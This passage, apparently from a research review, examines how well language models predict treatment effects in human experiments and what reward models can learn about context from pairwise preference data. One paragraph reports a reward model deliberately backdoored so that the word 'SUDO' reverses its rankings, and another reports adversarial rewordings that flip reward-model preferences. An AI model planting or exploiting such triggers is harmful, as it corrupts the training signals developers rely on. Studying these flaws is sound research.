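A forecaster who always predicts zero is wrong by the full size of each effect. This is a useful minimum standard, because a simulation that can't beat it doesn't help predict how large an effect will be. Li and Ji's main comparison is with regressions, but a rough comparison with always predicting zero is possible.

The real effects were small. Vlasceanu and colleagues, who ran the international experiment, reported in 2024 that the best intervention for each outcome raised belief by 2.3% and policy support by 2.6%, and that none increased tree planting. Effects measured in a single country look larger because of chance. With 80 people per condition, and assuming standard deviations of 25 points for the two attitudes and 40 for tree planting, chance alone would produce measured effects of about 3 and 5 points on average. Predicting no effect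 would have missed by perhaps 4 to 6 points, which would probably have beaten all three models with the basic prompt and roughly matched the results from the prompt about values.

### Predicting 70 American experiments

A study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 found much more favourable evidence. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which together had 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not select the results afterwards. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a cross-section of Americans in each condition, and the effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones.

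*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported the correlation of 0.85 mentioned above, over 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the data released with the *Nature* study and found a correlation of 0.81 over the 156 comparisons that tested a stated hypothesis.

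GPT-4's forecasts of experimental effects were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. GPT-4's accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though somewhat higher for white and Republican Americans. But the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones.

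An overestimate of this size can cancel the benefit of a high correlation. If the real effect is τ and the forecast is always 2τ, the correlation is perfect, but the error is

2τ − τ = τ

which is exactly the error from guessing zero. GPT-4's forecasts were not much better than this. Shao and colleagues found that their average squared error was only 10% lower than that of a guess of zero. When they multiplied all the forecasts by a common factor, estimated from the other experiments each time, it was 66% lower. This is about what the correlation implies, because the best common factor removes a share r² of the squared error when effects average close to zero, and 0.81² ≈ 0.66.

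So GPT-4's answers contained much of the information needed to predict the effects, but on the wrong scale. Correcting the scale requires real results from similar experiments. So does training a model on past experiments, which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

Shao and colleagues also counted how many forecasts were close to the real effect, meaning within 0.20 standard deviations of it after allowing for sampling error. Without rescaling, GPT-4 was close on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and a guess of zero was close on 72 because many of the real effects were so small. Zero was also close on 42 of GPT-4's 58 successes, so those 42 are weak evidence that the model had predicted anything. The other 16 are better evidence, because a model with equally noisy forecasts but no response to the interventions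 would have produced fewer than 2 such successes on average.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, experiments that compare many interventions at once, covering 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a model can predict the results of experiments by comparing GPT-4's predicted effects with real ones. Li and Ji tested whether researchers can trust simulated effects after checking only that the simulated answers are realistic. A model may predict effects well in some settings even if realistic answers don't reliably indicate which settings those are. Li and Ji recommend comparing predicted effects with observed ones wherever observed effects exist.

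The experiments also differed in ways that favour GPT-4.

| | Li and Ji | Ashokkumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 countries, analysed separately | United States |
| Subject | Climate change | Many subjects |
| Outcomes | Beliefs, policy support, tree planting | Mainly survey answers |
| Main model | Three small models | GPT-4 |
| Main measure | Average error | Correlation |

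A high correlation is easier to achieve over many subjects than over a narrow set of cases, for the reason given earlier about moral ratings. Some of the 70 experiments changed people's answers a lot and others hardly at all, so a model can do well by recognising which are which. A model has much less to recognise among eleven climate interventions with small effects. The lower correlations in the megastudies fit this explanation, since a megastudy's interventions usually share an aim and have more similar effects.

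The choice of outcome matters too. Survey experiments measure what people think after reading a text, and models' training data includes a great deal about what people think. It includes less about whether someone will spend time on a dull task to plant a tree. GPT-4 is also more capable than the three models Li and Ji used. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

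### When one circumstance changes the effect of another

Kinship may matter more when an illness is serious. Suppose that approval of smuggling the medicine rises by 40 percentage points when it is for one's own child and the illness is fatal, but by only 10 when the illness is mild. The 30-point difference between these effects is an interaction between kinship and severity. The main effect of kinship is its average effect across both kinds of illness, which is 25 points if they are equally common.

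Cui, Li and Zhou tested main effects and interactions from psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. An early version of their study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, covers 154 experiments with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, cite both the early and the published version and give ranges of 73–81% for main effects and 46–63% for interactions.

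One reason for the gap is that errors accumulate. An interaction is the difference between two shifts:

[m(1,1) − m(0,1)] − [m(1,0) − m(0,0)]

Here the first number is 1 for the child and 0 for the stranger, and the second is 1 for a fatal illness and 0 for a mild one. If the model's errors in the four versions are independent and each has variance σ², its error has variance σ² for a level, 2σ² for a shift and 4σ² for an interaction. The same arithmetic applies to sampling error in the human answers, so some of the interactions GPT-4 failed to reproduce may not have been real.

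A count of reproduced effects also rewards exaggeration. A model that responds too strongly to everything will find most of the real effects, and this one found many that weren't there, as Hullman and colleagues pointed out. Counting how often a model and people agree on whether an effect is statistically significant is fairer, but always predicting no effect does well on this measure. That prediction agrees with the human result in 60% of the 156 comparisons from the American experiments. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed 58% or 71% of the time, depending on how they estimated the noise in its forecasts.

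### Newer models

Stronger models still seem to exaggerate effects on some tasks but not on others. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, got good results without simulating participants. She gave models the registered plans for studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked directly for the size of each effect. She used only results that came out after a model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them.

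GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Without any rescaling, its average squared error was 0.021, which is 47% lower than the 0.040 from guessing zero for every effect. Guessing the average effect in the other papers gave an error of 0.035, and GPT-5.1, an older model, had an error of 0.030. The real effects rose by 0.86 for every 1.00 that GPT-6 Astra's forecasts rose, so its large forecasts were only slightly too large. Forecasts were more accurate when the registered plans were longer. The plans can include pilot results, which would make some effects easier to forecast.

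This is the strongest evidence that a current model can predict how people respond to changed circumstances, but it is not evidence that the model's own judgments change in the same way. A model could correctly predict that people will approve of smuggling more often when the patient is the citizen's child, yet give the same verdict itself in both versions.

Results are less consistent when models play participants. Hoq and Weninger compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some people saw a label from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 17% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

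The researchers also measured how far each label shifted the ratings of each headline within each political group. The correlation with the human shifts was 0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 0.85 for Gemma 2 9B, but GPT-5.2's shifts were about the same size as the human ones, while Gemma's were clearly too small. The direction of a shift is fairly easy to predict, since a label that calls a headline inaccurate makes it obvious which way the rating should go, but the size is harder to predict.

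Claude Sonnet 5.5 under-reacted in a test by Shao and colleagues, who simulated two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. In one, 4,003 Americans read that 79% of their fellow Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The effects Sonnet simulated on intentions, such as planning to talk about the subject, were close to the real ones in three of four comparisons. But the real effects were so small that a guess of zero was close enough in all four.

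Sonnet correctly predicted the direction in which the effect depended on how far people had misjudged the level of support beforehand, which a guess of zero can't do. But the simulated people's beliefs about what others think and do rose by only 0.065 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the 0.351 rise among real people. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this last result after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

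Simulated people can also seem to over-react because they are too alike. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so that they can compare experiments with different scales. Suppose that a message raises both human and simulated answers by 5 points. If human answers have a standard deviation of 25 and simulated ones only 10, the standardised effects are

5 / 25 = 0.2 and 5 / 10 = 0.5

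and the model appears to over-react by a factor of 2.5, although it shifted by exactly the right number of points.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes four leading models' exaggerated standardised effects to simulated people being too alike. The models' effects correlated with the human ones at 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.87 for Chiron, a model built to predict human behaviour. When an intervention had no significant effect on people, Chiron correctly found none in 14 comparisons, while the other models did so in only 2 to 5. It makes sense to report the shift in the original units as well, or to divide both effects by the human standard deviation. Shao and colleagues divided by the human standard deviation for the 70 American experiments, so GPT-4's exaggeration there is not just a result of simulated people being too alike.

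### Grading essays from a literacy trial

Models can distort a treatment effect even when all the participants are real. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) revisits a trial with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Some pupils had received lessons that build knowledge and vocabulary in science and social studies. Trained people graded the pupils' argumentative essays, and the lessons had an effect of 0.44 on the social studies essays.

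Yang and Wang had eight language models grade the essays with the same rubric and repeated the original analysis with each model's grades. The estimated effect of the lessons was positive in every case, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. GPT-oss-120B's grades correlated best with the human grades (0.73, compared with 0.65 for Gemma's) but showed only a modest effect. Choosing the model with the highest correlation would therefore not have given the effect closest to the human result.

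As with the moral cases, a model's errors cancel if they are the same on average for pupils who had the lessons and pupils who didn't. But a model that gives too little credit for the kind of writing the lessons improve will make the lessons look less useful than they are, even if it ranks most essays well.

Random errors also shrink a standardised effect, because they spread the grades out. If a model's errors had nothing to do with the lessons, the effect measured with its grades should be roughly the human effect multiplied by the model's correlation with the human grades. That gives 0.73 × 0.44 ≈ 0.32 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.65 × 0.44 ≈ 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma's actual effect was larger, so its errors may have slightly favoured the pupils who had the lessons. The human grades aren't perfect either, and the trial can't show that 0.44 is the true effect.

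Yang and Wang used a simulation, where the truth is known, to show that overall accuracy can be misleading. Three simulated graders read 10,000 patients' records to find out whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. The true effect is 1.00 in log-odds.

| How the grader goes wrong | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all records wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
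| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate grader gives the best estimate. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the new drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Choosing a different grader can even reverse a result. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a study of Russian state television, in which human coders had found that the news tends to credit the country's officials when the economy does well. Labels from some models led to the same conclusion, but labels from others implied that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news. To catch errors like these, a researcher can have people grade a random sample from each group and check whether the model's average error is the same in both.

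## What reward models learn about context from pairwise comparisons

Chatbots learn part of how they judge from the scores of reward models, so a chatbot whose judgments change too little with kinship may have learned this from scores that also change too little. Reward models learn to score from pairwise comparisons, which contain plenty of information about which answers people like but very little about how those preferences change with circumstances.

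### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function from the simple model of a judge. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible.

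Suppose that users ask a chatbot whether to smuggle the medicine, and that it can answer yes or no. The gap between the scores,

g(x) = r(x, yes) − r(x, no)

is the log-odds that annotators prefer yes. If 20% of them prefer it when the patient is a stranger and 60% when the patient is the user's child, the gap should rise from −1.39 to 0.41. The rise of about 1.8 is the human shift in log-odds, and a reward model with good change agreement reproduces it.

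The formula depends only on the gap. Adding any number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves the probabilities as they were:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Because c(x) can differ for every prompt, comparisons within a prompt never determine how one answer's score changes between prompts. The reward model in this table reproduces both human percentages exactly.

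| Patient | Score for yes | Score for no | Gap | Annotators who prefer yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.20 | 1.59 | −1.39 | 20% |
| User's child | −3.00 | −3.41 | 0.41 | 60% |

The score for yes falls by 3.2 points from the first prompt to the second, even though three times as many annotators prefer yes on the second. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

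The missing constant doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt are ranked, but it matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. Other kinds of data can supply it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an option to reject the answers, so that an answer's score becomes the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses labels on single answers, judged against two fixed thresholds, to determine a model that also estimates how much opinions vary. Even with such data, people may set a higher standard for an acceptable answer when a child's health is at stake, and a score measured relative to that standard would fall even though the answer was no worse.

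### Two reward models that fit the same data

If annotators judge the same two answers under both prompts, their comparisons can show how the gap changes. Ordinary datasets seldom contain such comparisons, because each prompt usually comes with its own answers.

Imagine a dataset with two kinds of comparison. When the patient is a stranger, 27% of annotators prefer yes to no. When the patient is the user's child, 73% prefer a polite no to a curt no, and no comparison includes a yes. Both of these reward models fit the data perfectly.

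| | Stranger: yes | Stranger: polite no | Child: yes | Child: polite no | Child: curt no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For the child, model A predicts that 73% of annotators would prefer yes to a polite no, and model B predicts 12%. Support for yes rises by 46 percentage points in model A and falls by 15 in model B. Neither more data of the same kind nor a test on held-out comparisons from the same dataset would distinguish between the models. Adding comparisons of a polite yes with a curt yes would show only what people think about tone. Distinguishing between the models requires a comparison, or a chain of comparisons, that connects a yes with a no under the child prompt.

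A real reward model can't set each score separately as this table does. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a single network has to score every combination of prompt and answer, so classical results about the Bradley–Terry model don't carry over directly. To score answers to a new prompt, the network extrapolates from similar prompts, perhaps questions about lying to protect a relative. It may do this well, since it usually starts out as a language model trained on a lot of text about families. But *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the answers or their features.

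Extrapolation can also produce no shift. A simple reward model might have a separate weight for "yes, when the patient is family" and be trained with the usual penalty on large weights. If no comparison depends on this weight, the penalty keeps it at zero, and the model gives "yes" the same score for the child as for the stranger.

### Circumstances that annotators imagine

So far the prompt has included who the patient is. If a user asks only "Should I smuggle this medicine?", annotators have to imagine the patient, and what they imagine is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not part of that input, including who the annotators are and which instructions they received.

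If half of the annotators imagine a stranger and half imagine the user's child, 40% will prefer yes, the average of 20% in one group and 60% in the other. The reward model learns a gap of −0.41 between yes and no, which is wrong for both patients, and the 40-point shift cannot be recovered from the data.

The blend is stranger when there are more than two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of beating the other answers. Suppose annotators also see an evasive answer, and their rankings depend on whom they imagine.

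| Imagined patient | Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 55% | No | Yes | Evasive |
| User's child | 45% | Yes | Evasive | No |

A 55% majority prefers "no" to "yes". But "yes" always beats the evasive answer, so it wins (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5% of its comparisons on average, while "no" wins only 55%. The reward model therefore scores "yes" highest. If the developer removed the evasive answer, "no" would score highest. The gap between a reward model's scores for "yes" and "no" can thus differ between two prompts just because the dataset included different alternative answers.

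The Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units to the average user. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

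If hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also tested hidden context in a real dataset, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. Then they measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests.

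| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two because its input doesn't include the standard the annotators were using. Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed this by training reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when annotators seem to have judged by different standards. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer can tell from a wide range that some circumstance matters, but not which circumstance or in which direction it shifts people's judgments. For this reason, Pitis and colleagues prefer to put the context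 into the prompt.

### Circumstances that annotators overlook

An annotator who is working quickly may miss the word "daughter" even when it is in the prompt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes an annotator's choice by

log-odds of choosing y₁ = β(v₁ − v₂) + η

where v₁ and v₂ are the values the annotator would give the answers on reflection, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a habit or default, such as favouring refusals. The data reveal only the left-hand side. For any values at all, some combination of attention and defaults explains the choices equally well, and neither a larger network nor more comparisons of the same kind can separate them.

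If annotators have no defaults, the comparisons show which answer they value more, but not by how much. Log-odds of 0.4 for the child could mean a value difference of 0.4 with full attention, or a difference of 1.6 with a quarter of full attention. So even a dataset that compares yes and no for both patients may understate how much people's considered judgments shift from one patient to the other. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly will also shift too little.

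### Whether scores depend on the prompt

These arguments concern what data can reveal, but other researchers have edited the inputs of trained reward models to see what their scores depend on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied models that score solutions to maths problems. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so the missing constant doesn't affect them.

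When Xu and colleagues deleted the problem and left only the solution, the scores barely changed. Deleting the final steps of the solution usually changed them more. They also had the models pick the best of several solutions when shown the correct problem, no problem, or a problem that belonged to a different solution. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four sets of problems.

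| | Best of 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best of 8 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no scoring | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Scored with the correct problem | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Scored with no problem | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Scored with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models give higher scores to internally consistent solutions and make little use of the problem. The right-hand column supports only part of this. Without the problem, the scorer kept about 70% of its benefit, probably because a written solution repeats most of the numbers it needs. With the wrong problem, the benefit vanished, so the scorer does compare the solution with the problem when there is one. Scores also changed most when the researchers replaced the numbers in the problem, as they should, because the old solution no longer answers the question. Measuring a shift in judgment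 requires changing a circumstance rather than deleting it.

Reward model scores can also change when they shouldn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly and looked for rewordings that would reverse the ranking. The researchers found the words that most affected the score gap, had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times.

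On a set of conversations about harm, edits found by a deliberate search for weaknesses reversed 41% of the rankings by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best open reward models, and between 31% and 53% of the rankings by the other models tested. Ordinary rewording would therefore reverse far fewer. Most of the edits changed the answers and left the prompt alone.

The exception was a reward model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted during training. Adding the meaningless word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the same conversations. Training data can therefore make a reward model respond very strongly to an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

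### Following a value or a surface feature

When several explanations fit the training data, a model's tendencies determine which one it applies to new cases. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured these tendencies in nine chat models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. All nine are much older than the best models of late 2026.

Each model read between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value always appeared with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and never changes. The researchers then swapped the surface features and had the model predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never changes, or one that corrects its errors and adapts.

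On average, the nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, and all of them scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them more examples made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25%, apparently because the reasoning was often about the surface features.

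The examples fit both explanations, so predicting from the surface feature isn't strictly an error, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. But telling the models to generalise from the value raised the average only to 33%, which is harder to excuse. The models could match options to values when the researchers named the values, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices.

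The benchmark tests chat models that learn from examples in a prompt. Reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons may behave differently, but their data has the same ambiguity. If answers that take family ties into account also tend to be warmer in tone, a reward model can fit the comparisons by rewarding warmth. The difference between its scores for an equally warm yes and no would then be the same whether the patient is a stranger or the user's child.

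### Response times

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses annotators' response times to help a reward model adapt to people whose preferences were not represented in its training data. An annotator who picks an answer at once probably prefers it more strongly than one who hesitates. Given some comparisons made by a new kind of person, the model predicts their other choices without retraining. A reward model faces a similar problem when circumstances change how people weigh considerations.

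Sun and colleagues assume that a score is a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for each kind of person. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, reduced to a single simplified layer. It averages the features of the answers the person chose over those they rejected, then applies a fixed linear conversion learned in training. As a person's preference for an answer grows stronger, the rate at which they choose it levels off, because it can't exceed 100%. A fixed linear conversion can't correct for this levelling off for every set of weights, so for some people the predictions stay wrong even after unlimited comparisons.

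Response times supply the missing information if people decide by drift-diffusion, a standard model in psychology. Evidence for one answer accumulates, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. Code each choice as +1 or −1, depending on which answer wins. The score gap is then

gap = ½ × average choice ÷ average response time

In the table, the preference triples in strength. The average choice only doubles, but the formula recovers the full difference. Times are in the model's own units.

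| Score gap | How often the better answer wins | Average choice | Average response time | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.15 | 3 |

Sun and colleagues prove that their model, given response times, adapts correctly to any new set of weights as the data grow. The result requires that many annotators with identical weights judge each comparison, so that averages are reliable, and that response times reflect only the decision. The last condition would be hard to meet for chatbot answers, which take different amounts of time to read. The researchers acknowledge that response times may be difficult to collect.

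Other experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On simulated choices by an unfamiliar kind of person, its accuracy rose from 69.4% with choices alone to 87.5% with response times added. For familiar kinds, it fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. In an experiment where 42 people chose between pairs of foods, accuracy for unfamiliar participants rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 examples.

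Sun and colleagues' proof that a model can't adapt from choices alone covers only the simplified layer, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible even for expressive transformers. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would recover the weights, because how often an answer wins depends on how strongly the person prefers it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also proposes a reward model that adapts to examples of preferences without response times. Response times are better seen as a way to learn more from each comparison. They can't replace a comparison that nobody made, so they wouldn't settle the disagreement between reward models A and B unless what people weigh in other cases also applies to the child.

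### What reward-model benchmarks score

Most benchmarks for reward models measure level agreement. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, a model also gains credit for scoring the good answers close together and well above the bad ones.

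The wrong answers in RewardBench 2's questions about staying on topic respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt, so a model that ignored the prompt would have little basis for choosing the right answer. This is close to testing the same answers under two prompts, though the benchmark doesn't do that. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gets 98.4% of these questions right, which is further evidence that good reward models use the prompt.

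*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer has its own new prompt, which describes a situation in which that answer is the best of the four. For instance, a request to define armed robbery becomes a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to check that the reward model's ranking doesn't depend on the wording.

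With this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order, so it would pick the best answer exactly 25% of the time and get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. The best results among the 24 models tested were 49.27% for picking the best answer and 69.97% for pairwise comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, got 67.99% of the pairwise comparisons right.

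The pairwise figure also limits how often the best model changes its mind correctly. Take two answers and the two prompts that favour them. The model can be right under both prompts, which means it reverses its preference as it should, or right under only one, which means it prefers the same answer regardless. It can also be wrong under both. If it is right 70% of the time overall, then

share right under both − share wrong under both = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40

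so it reverses correctly for at least 40% of the pairs of answers and at most 70%. For the remaining 30% to 60%, it either keeps the same preference or reverses in the wrong direction.

RMGAP mostly tests whether reward models follow fairly explicit requests about style. A model could do well on it and still miss the importance of a patient being the user's child, since no one in that case says which answer they want. *PairPref* (2026) comes closer to testing such cases, although it tests assistants, not reward models. It gives an assistant a user's lasting preference and one request, then offers the same four replies in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where the assistant should set it aside. Both benchmarks fix a right answer for each situation, so they can detect when a judgment fails to shift or shifts in the wrong direction, but not when it shifts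 by the wrong amount.

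## Preference data that changes the context and keeps the answers fixed

To learn how much the patient's identity matters, a reward model needs data in which people compare the same two answers, yes and no, once when the patient is a stranger and once when the patient is the user's child. Pitis and colleagues found no open dataset in which the context largely decided the preference, so they made one. They called it Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) because each item has two answers and two reasonable contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is better.

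One item is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in 1960s Canada. The second covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student preparing for a business competition.

RPR gives each context in two forms, a criterion and a scenario. The criterion states what the answer should do, such as consider the economic impact of pineapple on pizza. The scenario for that example describes a student and an assignment, and the model has to work out what the student would want.

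As in RMGAP, a reward model that ignores the context ranks the same answer higher in both contexts, so its accuracy is 50% however well it rates essays. Accuracy reliably above 50% requires using the context.

Some datasets include contexts but don't have this property. Preference Bench supplies a criterion, but a reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 89.4% without it and 91.5% with it. The better answer is usually obvious without the criterion, so a high score is little evidence that a model used it.

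### Why ordinary conversations are a poor substitute

AI companies already collect comparisons from users in many different circumstances. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that these comparisons can mislead because users often write the prompts themselves and then judge the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask about more specialised topics and also prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, when the preference actually comes from the experts. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both what users ask and which answers they prefer.

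The medicine case has the same problem. People who ask about medicine for their child are parents, and parents may judge law-breaking differently even when the patient is a stranger. Comparing them with users who ask about strangers would mix the effect of kinship with any difference between parents and other people. Randomly assigning people to the two versions avoids this.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn about features that nearly always occur together, such as questions about work and formal answers. They recommend targeted interventions when collecting data, and RPR's pairs of contexts are one example.

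### How the items were made and what models scored

Pitis and colleagues started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good answers, each better under one criterion. The instructions asked for criteria about unrelated qualities, not direct opposites such as brevity and detail. GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the pairs, with a warning that most would probably fail, and about 32,000 passed. For each criterion, it next wrote a scenario that implied the criterion without stating it, and another review removed more pairs. The final dataset has 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, which makes 22,334 combinations of prompt and context.

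The researchers checked the labels by judging 100 items of each form without seeing GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and agreed with those verdicts on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios. The table compares these agreement rates with the accuracy of several models from 2024 or earlier.

| | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
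| Mistral reward model 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Ordinary reward models already used a stated criterion well, but they did worse when they had to infer one from a scenario. *RewardAnything* (2025) takes the use of stated criteria further, describing reward models that score answers by any principle the developer writes in plain language, including principles the models have not seen before.

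Training on RPR nearly eliminated the errors, but the test items came from the same process as the training items, so the model may have partly learned how GPT-4 Turbo writes. Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another team, is a better test. It also pairs the same answers with different contexts, and training on RPR raised accuracy on it from 67.9% to 78.7%.

The researchers also tried a context that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher. On real users' comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, the RPR-trained model normally agreed with the users 77.2% of the time. With this context, agreement fell to 51.8%, a little under halfway to the 22.8% expected if the model had fully reversed its preferences. Without RPR training, the model's agreement fell only from 77.6% to 64.8%. Training on reversals made the model respond more to this unusual instruction, but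 still less than it should have.

### Two sources of error

Users often leave out facts that matter, so a chatbot has to guess the context before it can judge the answers. Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on the total error that separates the two steps. Let g(c) be the gap between the scores of yes and no that would match people's preferences in the true context c, and let ĝ(c) be the reward model's gap in that context. If the model guesses context ĉ, its actual output is ĝ(ĉ). Adding and subtracting ĝ(c) gives

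g(c) − ĝ(ĉ) = [g(c) − ĝ(c)] + [ĝ(c) − ĝ(ĉ)]

and since the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values,

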